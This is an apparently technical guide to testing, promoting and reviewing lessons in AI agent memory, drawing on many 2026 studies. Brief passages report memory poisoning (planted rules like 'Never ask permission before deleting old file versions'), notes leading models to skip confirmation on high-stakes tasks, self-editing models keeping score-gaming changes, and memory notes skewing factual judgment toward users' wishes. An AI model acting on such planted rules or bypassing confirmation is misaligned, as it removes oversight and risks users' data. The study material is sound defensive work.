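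A builder needs a check when the agent retrieves a lesson as well as when it writes one. In *Hippo*, the program finds the five most similar lessons and the model picks one or none. The model picked a lesson from the same type of task 75% of the time when one existed, but correctly picked nothing only 62% of the time when none did.

Storing a warning about similar tasks that have a different goal can also help. *STRATA* (2026) describes a simulated science task that an agent could solve without memory. With memory, the agent retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly and received a heavy penalty. Linking such procedures to warnings about tasks with the opposite goal raised the average score on the simulated science tasks from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. More abstract lessons were safer but helped less.

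### What narrow lessons cost

Suppose an agent handles 60 relevant tasks a year. A broad lesson that applies to all of them gets 60 tests, but if the builder splits it into six narrow lessons of equal size, each gets only 10. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 60 results and about 31 with 10. The narrowest lessons may never get enough tests. An agent that makes 10 sales a year to one dealer makes only two or three a quarter, so a lesson about that dealer this quarter will be out of date before it has been tested much. The next section covers how many trials a lesson needs.

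Narrow lessons also help with fewer tasks. In the banking study, the agents with memory had stored lessons from most of the other tasks by the time they first tried a late one. Even so, they solved 5 and 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 for the agent without memory. Nearly all the benefit of memory came when the same task returned, perhaps because each task depended on its own rule.

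But a broad lesson can do well on average and still do badly in some cases. Suppose the 60 tasks are sales to six kinds of buyer, ten to each. Opening with a high price gains $100 a sale with five kinds and loses $400 a sale with the sixth. The broad lesson earns $1,000 over the year, so it looks mildly useful, but a lesson that left out the sixth kind would earn $5,000.

The builder can get some of the benefits of both by recording the kind of buyer with every result. The agent follows the narrow wording, while the builder examines the results both pooled and by kind of buyer, and widens the lesson only when they agree across kinds. Fang and colleagues take a riskier approach, in which the system writes a specific lesson and a generic one from the same episode. An agent that failed at an online checkout would learn both to confirm the payment method before checkout and to verify all prerequisites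 before starting any operation. The generic lesson may be true, but one failed checkout is hardly evidence for it, and it is probably redundant for a current model.

### Preferences and claims about the world

Some lessons concern what a person wants, and others concern how things work. The person can confirm a preference in a sentence, whereas a claim about the world needs outcomes. Lessons often mix the two, so the agent should split them before storing either:

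| Task | Preference that the person can confirm | Claim that needs outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | This client wants the conclusion first in quarterly memos | Readers decide faster when the conclusion comes first |
| Research | The team doesn't want to spend more time on this approach | The approach can't work |
| Negotiation | The owner would rather wait than sell below target | Opening 15% above target raises the final price |
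| Advice | This user is comfortable negotiating | Negotiating rarely costs a candidate the offer |

If the agent stores a preference and a claim only as one combined lesson, it can mistake a person's agreement with the preference for evidence that the claim is true. For example, a user can confirm that they were pleased with the advice to negotiate, but not that the next user's employer will react the same way.

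Preferences can also distort an agent's judgment of facts. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had users describe a painful event and ask for kindness. With notes from those conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22% without memory. With notes from users who had suffered from careless feedback and wanted rigor, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A safer note would limit the preference to tone: "Use a gentle tone with this user when discussing setbacks. This does not change whether an answer is correct."

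Keeping general guidance separate from each user's preferences also makes it easier to share lessons between users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system that pools general guidance from many users but looks up preferences only for the user it is serving. Giving the agent wider access to other people's preferences did not necessarily improve its work.

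## Keeping a lesson on trial until evidence arrives

A lesson can go on trial if it includes a prediction of its effect. The program checks whether that effect appears while the agent continues its work. *Promotion* turns a provisional lesson into one the agent may use freely, and a *false promotion* is the promotion of a wrong or useless lesson. Stricter trials lead to fewer false promotions, but they take longer and reject more good lessons.

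### How StepLearn runs a trial

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, built a system called StepLearn for agents that use websites or do simulated household tasks. It lets the agent use a new lesson immediately but keeps it out of later episodes until it has passed a trial:

1. After each action, a program checks whether anything notable happened, such as a new page, an error or two steps without progress. If so, a small model proposes a lesson with a condition, a policy, an effect that would support it and an effect that would contradict it.
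2. The system saves a working copy and a trial copy. The agent can read the working copy from its next action until the episode ends. It can't see the trial copy.
3. In a later episode, the agent chooses an action. The program finds the hidden lessons that match the website and the type of action, and fixes their predictions before the action runs.
4. The program compares each prediction with what happened. The result supports the lesson, contradicts it or leaves the question open. Episodes that the lesson came from don't count, and each later episode counts at most once.

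Let *n* be the number of later episodes with a clear verdict and *n*⁺ the number that support the lesson. The system promotes the lesson when

*n*⁺ ≥ *m* and *n*⁺ ≥ *ρn*,

with *m* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.67. Two supporting episodes out of two are enough. Two out of three just miss, because 2/3 is 0.667, so a lesson with one contradiction needs three supporting episodes. The system rejects a lesson after at least two contradictions if they outnumber the supporting episodes. It also keeps monitoring promoted lessons and stops retrieving those that prove unhelpful.

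Hiding the lesson keeps the agent from making it come true, as the waiter did with his tips. But the program can then test only whether an effect follows actions the agent chose anyway, not whether reading the lesson would improve the agent's choices. Zhao, Li and colleagues leave the second question to future work.

They compared StepLearn with several other systems on 155 website tasks and 134 household tasks, running each task five times. The best of the other systems was EvoTest, which revises the agent's configuration after each episode. The table gives average success rates, including those for versions of StepLearn with one part removed.

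| System | Websites, GPT-5-mini | Household, GPT-5-mini | Websites, Qwen3.5-35B | Household, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 46.5% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| EvoTest | 55.6% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 83.9% |
| StepLearn | 59.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| Lessons written only after the episode | 56.6% | 81.6% | 49.8% | 86.9% |
| No use of new lessons within the episode | 56.8% | 81.8% | 51.2% | 87.2% |
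| No removal of unhelpful lessons | 57.0% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 84.2% |

Removing unhelpful lessons mattered most on household tasks. When GPT-5-mini worked without this removal, its success rate fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. The researchers never removed the promotion test, so these results support the system as a whole but don't show how much the trial contributed. On website tasks, the agent could also read up to two successful past episodes that had not gone through any trial.

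### Finding an effect that appears soon

StepLearn can run trials quickly because a program can check the effect of most actions immediately, such as whether a web page changed. In open-ended work, something relevant often happens well before the final result. To find it, the builder can trace the events between the agent's action and the final result, and pick the first one that the agent will see and that could turn out either way.

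| Lesson | Final result | Earlier effect to check | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the conclusion first in this client's quarterly memos | The memo helps the client decide | The client leaves the opening where it is | Whether the conclusion is sound |
| Open 15% above target with this dealer | The sale brings more than a lower opening would have | The dealer makes a counteroffer within three days | The final price |
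| Don't try a fifth variation that keeps the assumption behind the first four | The team spends its time on better ideas | A small, cheap test of such a variation also fails | Variations that change the assumption |
| Tell users to negotiate a job offer | The user ends up better off | The employer replies without withdrawing the offer | Users who never report back |

An early effect can justify promoting a lesson only in the part that the effect tests. For example, after the dealer makes several counteroffers, the selling agent may promote "this dealer still negotiates after a high opening", but the claim that a high opening raises the price stays on trial.

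Some early effects favor promoting a lesson regardless of its content. When StepLearn has to wait for the end of an episode, a success can support a pending lesson, but a failure counts against it only if the agent was also stuck in a loop. If the agent usually succeeds, even a lesson that made no difference would therefore collect far more support than contradiction.

### How often a useless lesson passes

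A correct prediction is weak evidence if the event would have happened anyway. Suppose the dealer makes a counteroffer half the time, whatever the agent does. StepLearn's rule promotes a lesson that passes its first two trials, so a useless lesson that predicts a counteroffer has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of being promoted at that point. If it passes one and fails the other, testing continues and it can still be promoted later. The table assumes that trials are independent and continue until the rule promotes or rejects the lesson.

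| How often the event happens anyway | Useless lessons that pass the first two trials | Useless lessons eventually promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 9% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 70% | 49% | About 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 97% |

One lesson that StepLearn promoted was to click the "My Account" link to reach a customer's account page on a shopping site. The predicted result was a new web address and progress on the task, and only an error would have counted against the lesson. The advice is sound, but clicking a link rarely produces an error, so the lesson was unlikely to fail.

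The builder should therefore estimate how often the event happens without the lesson and use that rate to set the threshold for promoting it. For an event with a 50% base rate, the builder could require at least eight correct predictions in ten trials. A useless lesson would pass 5% of the time, and a lesson that raises the event's frequency to 80% would pass 68% of the time. StepLearn's rule would promote 88% of the useful lessons, but also 40% of the useless ones.

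How much this matters depends on how many candidate lessons are useful in this sense. If 20 out of 100 are useful and the rest are useless, StepLearn's rule promotes about 18 useful lessons and 32 useless ones, while the ten-trial rule promotes about 14 useful lessons and 4 useless ones.

### Testing many lessons

An agent that keeps proposing lessons will eventually propose a useless one that scores well by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this in small Qwen models that repeatedly edited their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score on 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the models still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those brought no gain on new questions.

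ZayxShawn's alternative is a test that remains valid however often the builder checks the results. The agent does each task with and without the change. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when only the changed version succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old version does. Ties leave it unchanged. The agent adopts the change if the score reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins and one loss. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The test also missed some real improvement in one experiment, where accuracy rose by about 14 points, compared with 18 under the simple rule.

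The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so a hundred useless changes could still produce five false promotions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. Its system, TRUST, allots part of a fixed error budget to each test and can use a more lenient test after it has accepted more changes. On three benchmarks, 45.59% of the changes accepted under the "keep it if the score rose" rule made the agents worse, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

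Both methods rely on questions that have known answers and that an agent can attempt twice. Few clients would compare two versions of a memo often enough for one version to win eight times in a row.

### What noise costs

Sometimes the only available measure is whether the whole task went well. The builder then has to compare success rates with and without the lesson, and small improvements take a great many tasks to detect. Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives the standard formula for the number of tasks needed in each group:

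*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that a useless lesson will appear to make a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the comparison will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

Telling a 60% success rate from 50% takes 384 tasks with the lesson and 384 without, according to the formula (7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01). MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389. The last column below shows how long an agent with 60 relevant tasks a year would need.

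| Success without the lesson | Success with the lesson | Tasks in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 389 | 13 years |
| 50% | 70% | 95 | 3 years |
| 50% | 80% | 40 | 16 months |
| 50% | 90% | 21 | 8 months |

Most agents doing open-ended work will never prove a ten-point improvement this way. They may do better by measuring something more detailed, such as the sale price instead of whether the sale went well, or an early result that the lesson affects more strongly.

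The builder can also require less evidence when a mistake would do less harm. Suppose a lesson has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, its predicted event happens 80% of the time, and if it is wrong, 50% of the time. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the lesson is right by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failed one multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After two correct predictions, the odds are 2.56 to 1, a probability of 72%. That clears the 67% threshold for a lesson whose potential harm is twice its potential gain. A third correct prediction raises the probability to just over the 80% needed when the harm is four times the gain.

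The starting estimate matters a great deal. If only one in five of the agent's lessons of this kind is right, two correct predictions raise the chance that this lesson is right to just 39%.

### Forecasting the stock market

In *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, tested lessons on a task with late and very noisy feedback. Their agent looked at a chart of a stock's last 20 trading days and predicted the stock's direction over the next five. The charts covered Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The agent drew lessons from data for 2013 to 2016 and then made predictions for 2017.

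In the full system, a second model reviewed about 16 predictions at a time once the results were known. It compared the agent's reasoning with and without the stored rules, then added a note to each rule's evidence log on whether the rule had helped or hurt and under what conditions. The system never deleted or rewrote these notes. It retired rules that kept doing harm but preserved their logs, so that it could avoid the same mistakes in later rules. It also wrote guidance on when to make no prediction and which rules to trust when they conflicted.

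| What the agent used | Correct direction | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% ± 2.2 | 0.16% |
| Every rule, without curation | 46.3% ± 2.9 | −0.08% |
| Rules that the model scored and rewrote | 51.1% ± 1.8 | 0.14% |
| Rules with permanent logs and retirement | 56.5% ± 1.0 | 0.33% |

Uncurated rules made the agent perform worse than it did with no rules, and rewriting them only brought it back to the no-rules level. Cui and colleagues argue that rewriting a rule loses evidence because results from the old wording no longer apply to the new one. The full system did better than both, but it differed from them in several ways, so the study can't show whether the logs, the retirements or the extra guidance caused the improvement.

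The study covers five large technology companies and one test year in a mostly rising market. The margins come from repeating the test on the same year's data, so they don't show how well the rules would work in another year. The researchers also don't report how often these stocks rose, so we can't tell whether the agent would have beaten someone who always predicted a rise. I think the harm from uncurated rules is the more useful finding, since it fits the other evidence on storing everything, and I'd treat the 56.5% figure as provisional.

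### Finding out whether the lesson caused the result

An agent retrieves a lesson on some tasks and not others, and those tasks may differ in difficulty. A lesson for awkward customers will seem to do harm simply because awkward customers are harder to please. To avoid this, the program can withhold the lesson at random. Each time the lesson applies, a random draw decides whether the agent sees it, and the program logs the draw. The estimated effect is

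average result with the lesson − average result without it.

Withholding the lesson on half the tasks gives the most precise estimate for a given number of tasks. If the program withholds it on only one task in five, it needs about 56% more tasks for the same precision. While the lesson is provisional, the builder can limit the draw to tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) shows why a program may need to randomize which memories the agent reads, as well as which it stores. In two benchmarks built on long conversations, the search step never retrieved many of the memories needed to answer the questions: 54% in one benchmark and 67% in the other. Adding or deleting a memory that is never retrieved changes nothing, so its measured value is about zero, and a builder can't tell from that value whether the memory is useless or untested.

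Behnam and Wang's solution reserves a few places in the model's context for randomly chosen memories, on a schedule that gives each memory nearly the same number of turns. Their rule deletes a memory only when the evidence is clearly negative. With random retrieval, the rule deleted 5.2 needed memories for every 100 places it freed, compared with 10.9 when the researchers randomized only which memories were in the store. But a memory's measured value on one set of questions was a poor predictor of its value on others. This is another reason to record the kind of task with every result when testing a lesson.

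When an agent can repeat a task, a paired comparison is more direct. *UPLIFTMEM* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent on the same task with and without a set of memories and defines the set's *uplift* as the difference in results. In one example, an agent without memory buys a suitable $49 backpack for a customer with a $60 limit. With a relevant memory, it follows an old recommendation and buys one for $89.

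UpliftMem scores whole sets because memories can help or interfere with each other. On a test of when an agent should rely on its memory, scoring sets raised accuracy by about nine points over scoring each memory alone, with both of the small Qwen models tested. The system also chooses which extra comparisons to run. If *μ* is the expected difference between two sets and *s* measures how far a new run is likely to shift that estimate, the value of the run is

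*s* × (φ(*t*) − *t*Φ(−*t*)), with *t* = |*μ*|/*s*,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. A run is worth 0.40*s* when the two sets seem equally good but only 0.008*s* when one leads by 2*s*, because the result would then rarely change the choice. Choosing runs this way beat choosing the same number at random by 10.6 and 13.9 points. A builder with few chances to test lessons should likewise spend them on close decisions.

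Comparing one run that uses a lesson with one that doesn't proves little, because outcomes can change even when the settings don't. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember*, a report on IBM's memory software, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome when they reran an agent with identical settings. Negotiations can rarely be rerun, so the builder has to test the lesson by withholding it at random across different sales.

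A lesson deserves no credit for a result if the agent ignored it, so a trial should check whether the agent followed the lesson. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this in four memory systems by tampering with what the agents read. Damaging the records of past episodes usually hurt performance, but corrupting the written lessons or replacing them with irrelevant text often changed little. With ReasoningBank, agents did worse when the researchers removed the lessons, but barely worse when they replaced them with meaningless symbols, so some of the benefit may come from having any text in that place. Results with Gemini 3 Pro were similar.

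Other written notes have had strong effects, such as leading Claude models to skip confirmation on high-stakes tasks. A builder therefore has to measure each lesson's influence separately, for example by giving the agent an irrelevant note of the same length when withholding the lesson. The program should also check what the agent did, such as whether it opened 15% above target. StepLearn doesn't count an agent's own report that it used a lesson as evidence for promotion. Similarly, *ConMem* (2026) treats a memory's effect as neutral if the model didn't use it.

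It is safer to compare all sales with the lesson against all sales without it, then adjust for how often the agent complied. Dropping the sales in which the agent ignored the lesson can bring back the bias that the random draw removed. For example, if the agent opens high only with eager buyers, the remaining sales will go well anyway. Suppose the agent opens high in 60% of sales with the lesson and 20% without it, and the share of good sales is 4 percentage points higher with the lesson. The lesson changed the opening in 40% of sales, so opening high added about 4/0.40 = 10 percentage points in those sales, assuming the lesson had no other effect.

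### Counting support when lessons merge

Merging similar lessons saves space but can corrupt the record of how much evidence supports them. IBM's software combines related lessons into one guideline and records how many lessons support it. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version lost the count when it rebuilt the merged entry. Another version counted a lesson twice whenever the model listed it twice in the same merge. The software now checks that total support is the same before and after merging.

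Even a correct total can mislead, because the agent could write up to three lessons from a single episode. Storing the identity of each supporting episode is safer. If one lesson came from episodes 3, 7 and 9 and a similar one from episodes 7, 9 and 12, the merged lesson has four supporting episodes, although adding the counts would give six. Separate episodes can also share a source, which the next section discusses.

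A high count shows only that the agent has reached the same conclusion many times. One well-supported IBM guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so when it saw five items on the first page, it concluded it had reached the end and missed the rest. The developers had to correct the guideline by hand, and Jayaram and colleagues now say they wouldn't run such a memory unattended without some signal of correctness or recency.

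A lesson should therefore have separate counts for the episodes that suggested it and the trials that tested it. When StepLearn merges a new proposal into a provisional lesson, for example, it records the source episode but does not count it as support. If a merge changes what the lesson predicts, the earlier trials did not test the new prediction, so the new version needs its own trial.

### Overdue results, expiry and withdrawal

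A trial needs an end date as well as criteria for passing. Zhao, Li and colleagues give no time limit for StepLearn's provisional lessons, so a lesson whose predictions are never confirmed or refuted could stay in the store indefinitely. The builder can prevent this by giving each lesson a number of results to collect, a review date and an expiry date when the agent stores it.

| Situation | Rule |
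|---|---|
| The result is not yet due | Keep the lesson on trial and count nothing |
| The result is overdue | Ask for it once and allow one extension |
| The result is still missing after the extension | Record it as missing, neither for nor against the lesson |
| The expiry date arrives before enough results do | Remove the lesson from the trial and keep its log |
| A promoted lesson's expected effect stops appearing | Return the lesson to a hidden trial |
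| A use causes serious harm, or the conditions behind the lesson change | Suspend the lesson at once and review it |

Missing results can hide failures, so the builder should calculate what the success rate would be if every missing result were a failure. Suppose ten users follow an agent's advice to negotiate, four report that it went well and six never reply. The success rate is 100% among those who replied, but the true rate could be from 40% to 100%. If the lesson would fail its test at 40%, these replies aren't enough to decide whether it passes.

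Withdrawal needs a threshold too. *Post-commit violation rate*, a measure from *When Should Agents Remember* (2026), is the share of a promoted lesson's later uses in which its expected effect does not appear. The builder should judge this rate over a reasonable number of uses. A good lesson that works 80% of the time has an 82% chance of failing twice in a row at some point in 50 uses, so a rule that withdrew lessons after two straight failures would eventually remove most good ones.

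An agent should keep the log of a withdrawn lesson, as in the market study, so that it doesn't later propose the lesson again as a new idea. Some products already separate withdrawal from deletion. When a user of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud, the agent marks the memory down but doesn't delete it. The user has to do that in the settings.

Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant, deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart when the assistant successfully checks an entry and uses it. The 28-day limit works for facts about a codebase, because the assistant can compare them with the current code. But a lesson about annual contracts would disappear long before its first result arrived.

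A builder who applies this rule to lessons has to keep both the check and the timer. If use alone reset the timer, an agent that often advised people on painful conversations with their parents could keep a lesson for years without learning how any of those conversations went. Such a lesson should expire on a fixed date, however often the agent uses it, unless a person with a sound basis for judging it approves it first.

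## Which lessons to put to a person

Some lessons can never finish a trial because their results never arrive, and others could do serious harm before the trial ends. The builder can ask a person about these lessons, but people have limited time and make mistakes too.

### What a reviewer can add

- **Knowledge of the field.** Someone who trades in used equipment may know that most dealers make a counteroffer whatever the opening price, so a counteroffer is weak evidence for a lesson about high openings.
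- **A correction.** A reviewer who knows the right action can supply it instead of only rejecting the lesson. In the banking study, corrections helped the agent more than a bare verdict of right or wrong.
- **A decision about risk.** The owner of the equipment can decide whether a better price is worth losing some buyers. More data can't settle that, because it depends on what the owner wants.

Reviewers cannot know outcomes that nobody has seen, such as what a buyer would have paid after a lower opening price or what happened to users who never came back. So the program should record an approval as a judgment, with the reviewer's name and reasons, and not count it as a successful trial of the lesson.

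### When a review is worth its cost

A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to stored facts, such as a shipping address that a user gave 60 days ago. An agent can send printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before it ships something valuable. If a mistake would be very harmful and the check is unreliable, the agent should decline without checking, because even a positive result would not make the shipment safe enough. In simulated tool-use tasks, a system that chose checks this way spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy, with nearly the same rate of harm.

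The same reasoning works for lessons. As before, let *p* be the chance that a lesson is right, *g* the gain if it is right and *h* the harm if it is wrong. Suppose the reviewer approves a share *s* of right lessons and a share *ℓ* of wrong ones (the reviewer's leniency), and a review costs *c*. The average result of asking and following the answer is

*spg* − *ℓ*(1 − *p*)*h* − *c*.

The table compares this with storing the lesson without asking. It assumes that the lesson has a 70% chance of being right and would gain $1,000 if it is, the reviewer approves 90% of right lessons and 20% of wrong ones, and a review costs $10.

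| Harm if wrong | Store without asking | Ask and follow the answer | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $640 | $608 | $0 | Store |
| $2,000 | $100 | $500 | $0 | Ask |
| $20,000 | −$5,300 | −$580 | $0 | Refuse |

With these numbers, asking the reviewer is best when the harm is between about $330 and $10,300. Above that range, the builder should refuse the lesson even if the reviewer approves it, because about 9% of the lessons this reviewer approves will still be wrong. A narrower lesson or a stricter reviewer could change the answer.

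Four features of a lesson make a review more valuable:

- **High harm if wrong.** A mistake loses a large sale or a user's job offer.
- **Wide scope.** One wrong lesson affects many kinds of task.
- **Frequent reuse.** The gain and the harm grow with every use, but the builder pays for the review once.
- **Evidence that will never arrive.** Nobody will notice the mistake and withdraw the lesson, so the harm continues.

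A builder should first send the reviewer the lessons with the most of these features, if the reviewer can tell right lessons from wrong ones. If *s* and *ℓ* are equal, the reviewer's answer carries no information, however much is at stake.

### Repeated observations from one source

Suppose that five agents each report that a supplier is unreliable. The builder has five pieces of evidence if each agent dealt with the supplier separately, but only one if they all read the same old memo. Suppose also that a report of trouble is 1.6 times as likely if the supplier is unreliable as if it is reliable. Starting from even odds, five independent reports raise the probability that the supplier is unreliable to 91%, but one report copied five times raises it only to 62%.

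Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built a system called GovMem to keep agents from counting such copies as separate support. It works in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations into one candidate lesson and keeps the source, prompt and environment of each.
2. It estimates how much independent support the lesson has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or some earlier text don't count as separate votes.
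3. It searches for evidence against the lesson and checks whether the lesson's scope fits the intended use.
4. It decides to *promote* the lesson, *reject* it or mark it *needs review*, which sends it to a person.

In synthetic tests, when a system promoted lessons because they were repeated, 59.7% of the promoted lessons were unsafe to promote. Counting distinct sources instead didn't help (62.5%), because different sources can still depend on each other. GovMem cut the rate to 4.0% while still promoting 96% of the good lessons, and it sent 15.1% of candidates to a person. But the researchers built these tests around the same signals that GovMem uses.

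They then tried it on 120 candidate lessons from their own project's records and reports. People had judged 67 of these safe to promote. The table compares GovMem with four other policies. The last column estimates the weekly review workload if an agent proposes 200 lessons a week and each review takes five minutes.

| Policy | Promoted automatically | Promoted wrongly | Sent to a person | Weekly review time |
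|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote whatever is repeated | 120 | 53 | 0 | None |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 | 0.7 hours |
| Let GPT-5.5 decide | 72 | 7 | 45 | 6.3 hours |
| Send all non-independent evidence to a person | 61 | 2 | 59 | 8.2 hours |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 | 11.5 hours |

GovMem's *review burden*, the share of candidates it sends to a person, was 0.692 here, compared with 0.151 in the synthetic tests. At 200 candidates a week, a person would have to review about 138. GovMem also promoted only 30 of the 67 good lessons without human review.

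The researchers set aside 35 of the 120 candidates while they developed GovMem. It promoted nine of those 35, one of them wrongly, for a false promotion rate of 11.1% (interval 0% to 37.5%). That was also the only error among its 31 promotions on the full set, where the rate was 3.2%. A single error is too little data to estimate how often GovMem would be wrong elsewhere.

The fourth policy in the table is much simpler. It sends a person every candidate whose evidence isn't independent and checks the source and scope of the rest. Compared with letting GPT-5.5 decide, it needed 14 more reviews (70 minutes) and avoided five wrong promotions. GovMem needed another 24 reviews (two hours) to avoid one more wrong promotion. That difference could easily be luck, so the simple policy is the better starting point. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't clearly beat it, but argue that its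 structured records may help a builder automate more decisions later.

A builder with two hours a week has time for only 24 reviews. The other lessons in the queue should stay provisional or expire. If the system promotes them after a waiting period, wrong lessons can get through when the reviewer is busy.

### A human check of 133 candidates

Qi and colleagues also tested GovMem's method on records from SWE-agent and OpenHands, two systems in which agents fix software. The method made no false promotions in early pilots, which used labels partly assigned by a program. The researchers then built a harder set of 361 candidates and chose 133 for people to examine: 11 that had passed an automatic check, 72 that the method had promoted and 50 borderline cases.

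Two reviewers independently labeled all 133 candidates, then settled their disagreements. They found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the verification check, and marked the other 19 as needing further review. The supposed verification was often a testing tool's standard output, a list of files or the agent's own account of its debugging, and evidence that a test ran doesn't necessarily establish that the lesson is true.

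The researchers picked these candidates because they were likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't mean that agents never write a good lesson. They also set a strict standard, requiring each lesson to have independent or verified support, a clear scope and no strong counterexample. Even so, these agents worked on programming, where easy ways to verify results are common, and a memo-writing agent's log contains even less that a program could use as proof.

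### Human knowledge and human approval

People can clearly write useful guidance for agents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one class of tasks. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills that people had written or selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of those combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills:

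| Agent and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that on the first version of the benchmark, curated skills produced a similar gain, 16.2 points, but self-written ones caused a loss of only 1.3 points.

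Bad content explains only part of the newer, larger loss. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. There were real errors too. One self-written skill stated that a 3D scan used millimeters, and the agent followed it to a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, while the curated skill warned against that very assumption. (The developers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well.)

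This comparison provides little evidence about reviewing lessons. The agents wrote their skills from the task description before attempting the task, and *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that they used these skills immediately instead of saving them for later tasks. The human-curated skills contained people's own expertise, not lessons that an agent had written and a person had approved. They were also tested in an easy setting. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance fell substantially when agents had to choose the right skills themselves, especially among irrelevant ones.

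People also don't always write better guidance. In *Skill∞* (2026), skills improved by an automatic method scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills. SkillsBench scores every attempt with a test, so the result may not hold for tasks without one. Human-curated skills also made agents do worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to skills that prescribe one "correct" procedure without stating when it applies. A reviewer can cause the same problem by approving a lesson that doesn't state when it applies.

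*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of review itself. Its agents started with some expert-written knowledge and made notes as they learned to use Microsoft's online office programs from 50 practice tasks. An expert then corrected the notes and froze them. On 36 PowerPoint tasks, an OpenAI agent completed 9 without notes, 17 with its unchecked notes and 19 with the corrected ones. The review therefore added two tasks, which could be chance. Most of the gain came from the notes and the expert knowledge behind them.

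Human review was more clearly useful against dangerous notes. The researchers gave the agent 60 instructions designed to plant a harmful rule in its memory. Automatic filters stopped 47, and human reviewers removed the remaining 13, including "Never ask permission before deleting old file versions". A reviewer can tell that this rule is dangerous just by reading it, but can't tell from the wording alone whether "Opening 15% above target gets a better price" is a bad lesson.

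Reviewers took about 72 seconds to check a note by hand and 8.4 seconds with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases and let them accept a note with one click. At those speeds, 138 reviews would take 2.8 hours by hand or 19 minutes with the tool, instead of 11.5 hours. These speeds may not apply to negotiation lessons, because the reviewer has to read the negotiation, while an expert in PowerPoint can often tell from the text alone whether a menu command exists. Nguyen and colleagues measured how fast reviewers worked with the tool, but not how many errors they missed while using it.

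### Reviewing changes in batches

Anthropic's "dreaming" feature makes it easy to reject a batch of changes to an agent's memory. According to the feature's documentation, *Dreams*, each job reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a separate new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries and adds new insights. The original store stays unchanged, so the developer can inspect the new one and discard it. The feature, which is still a research preview, can apply its changes automatically or hold them for review.

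Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming partly as a way to correct mistakes. Yang's *Anthropic Reveals the Memory Architecture of Claude Agents* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case in which Claude noted the wrong location for a building in a video game and kept walking in circles. During dreaming, Claude compared the note with the original session log, found the error and fixed it. Dreaming can correct a mistake this way only when the log contains the right answer.

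Reorganizing a store of lessons can produce hundreds of changes, more than anyone will read carefully. The builder can have a program compare the old and new versions and send a person only the changes that add a lesson or that widen an existing lesson's scope, remove one of its conditions or raise its stated certainty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that people approve the most serious decisions one by one, watch for exceptions among less serious ones and review only overall results for the least serious.

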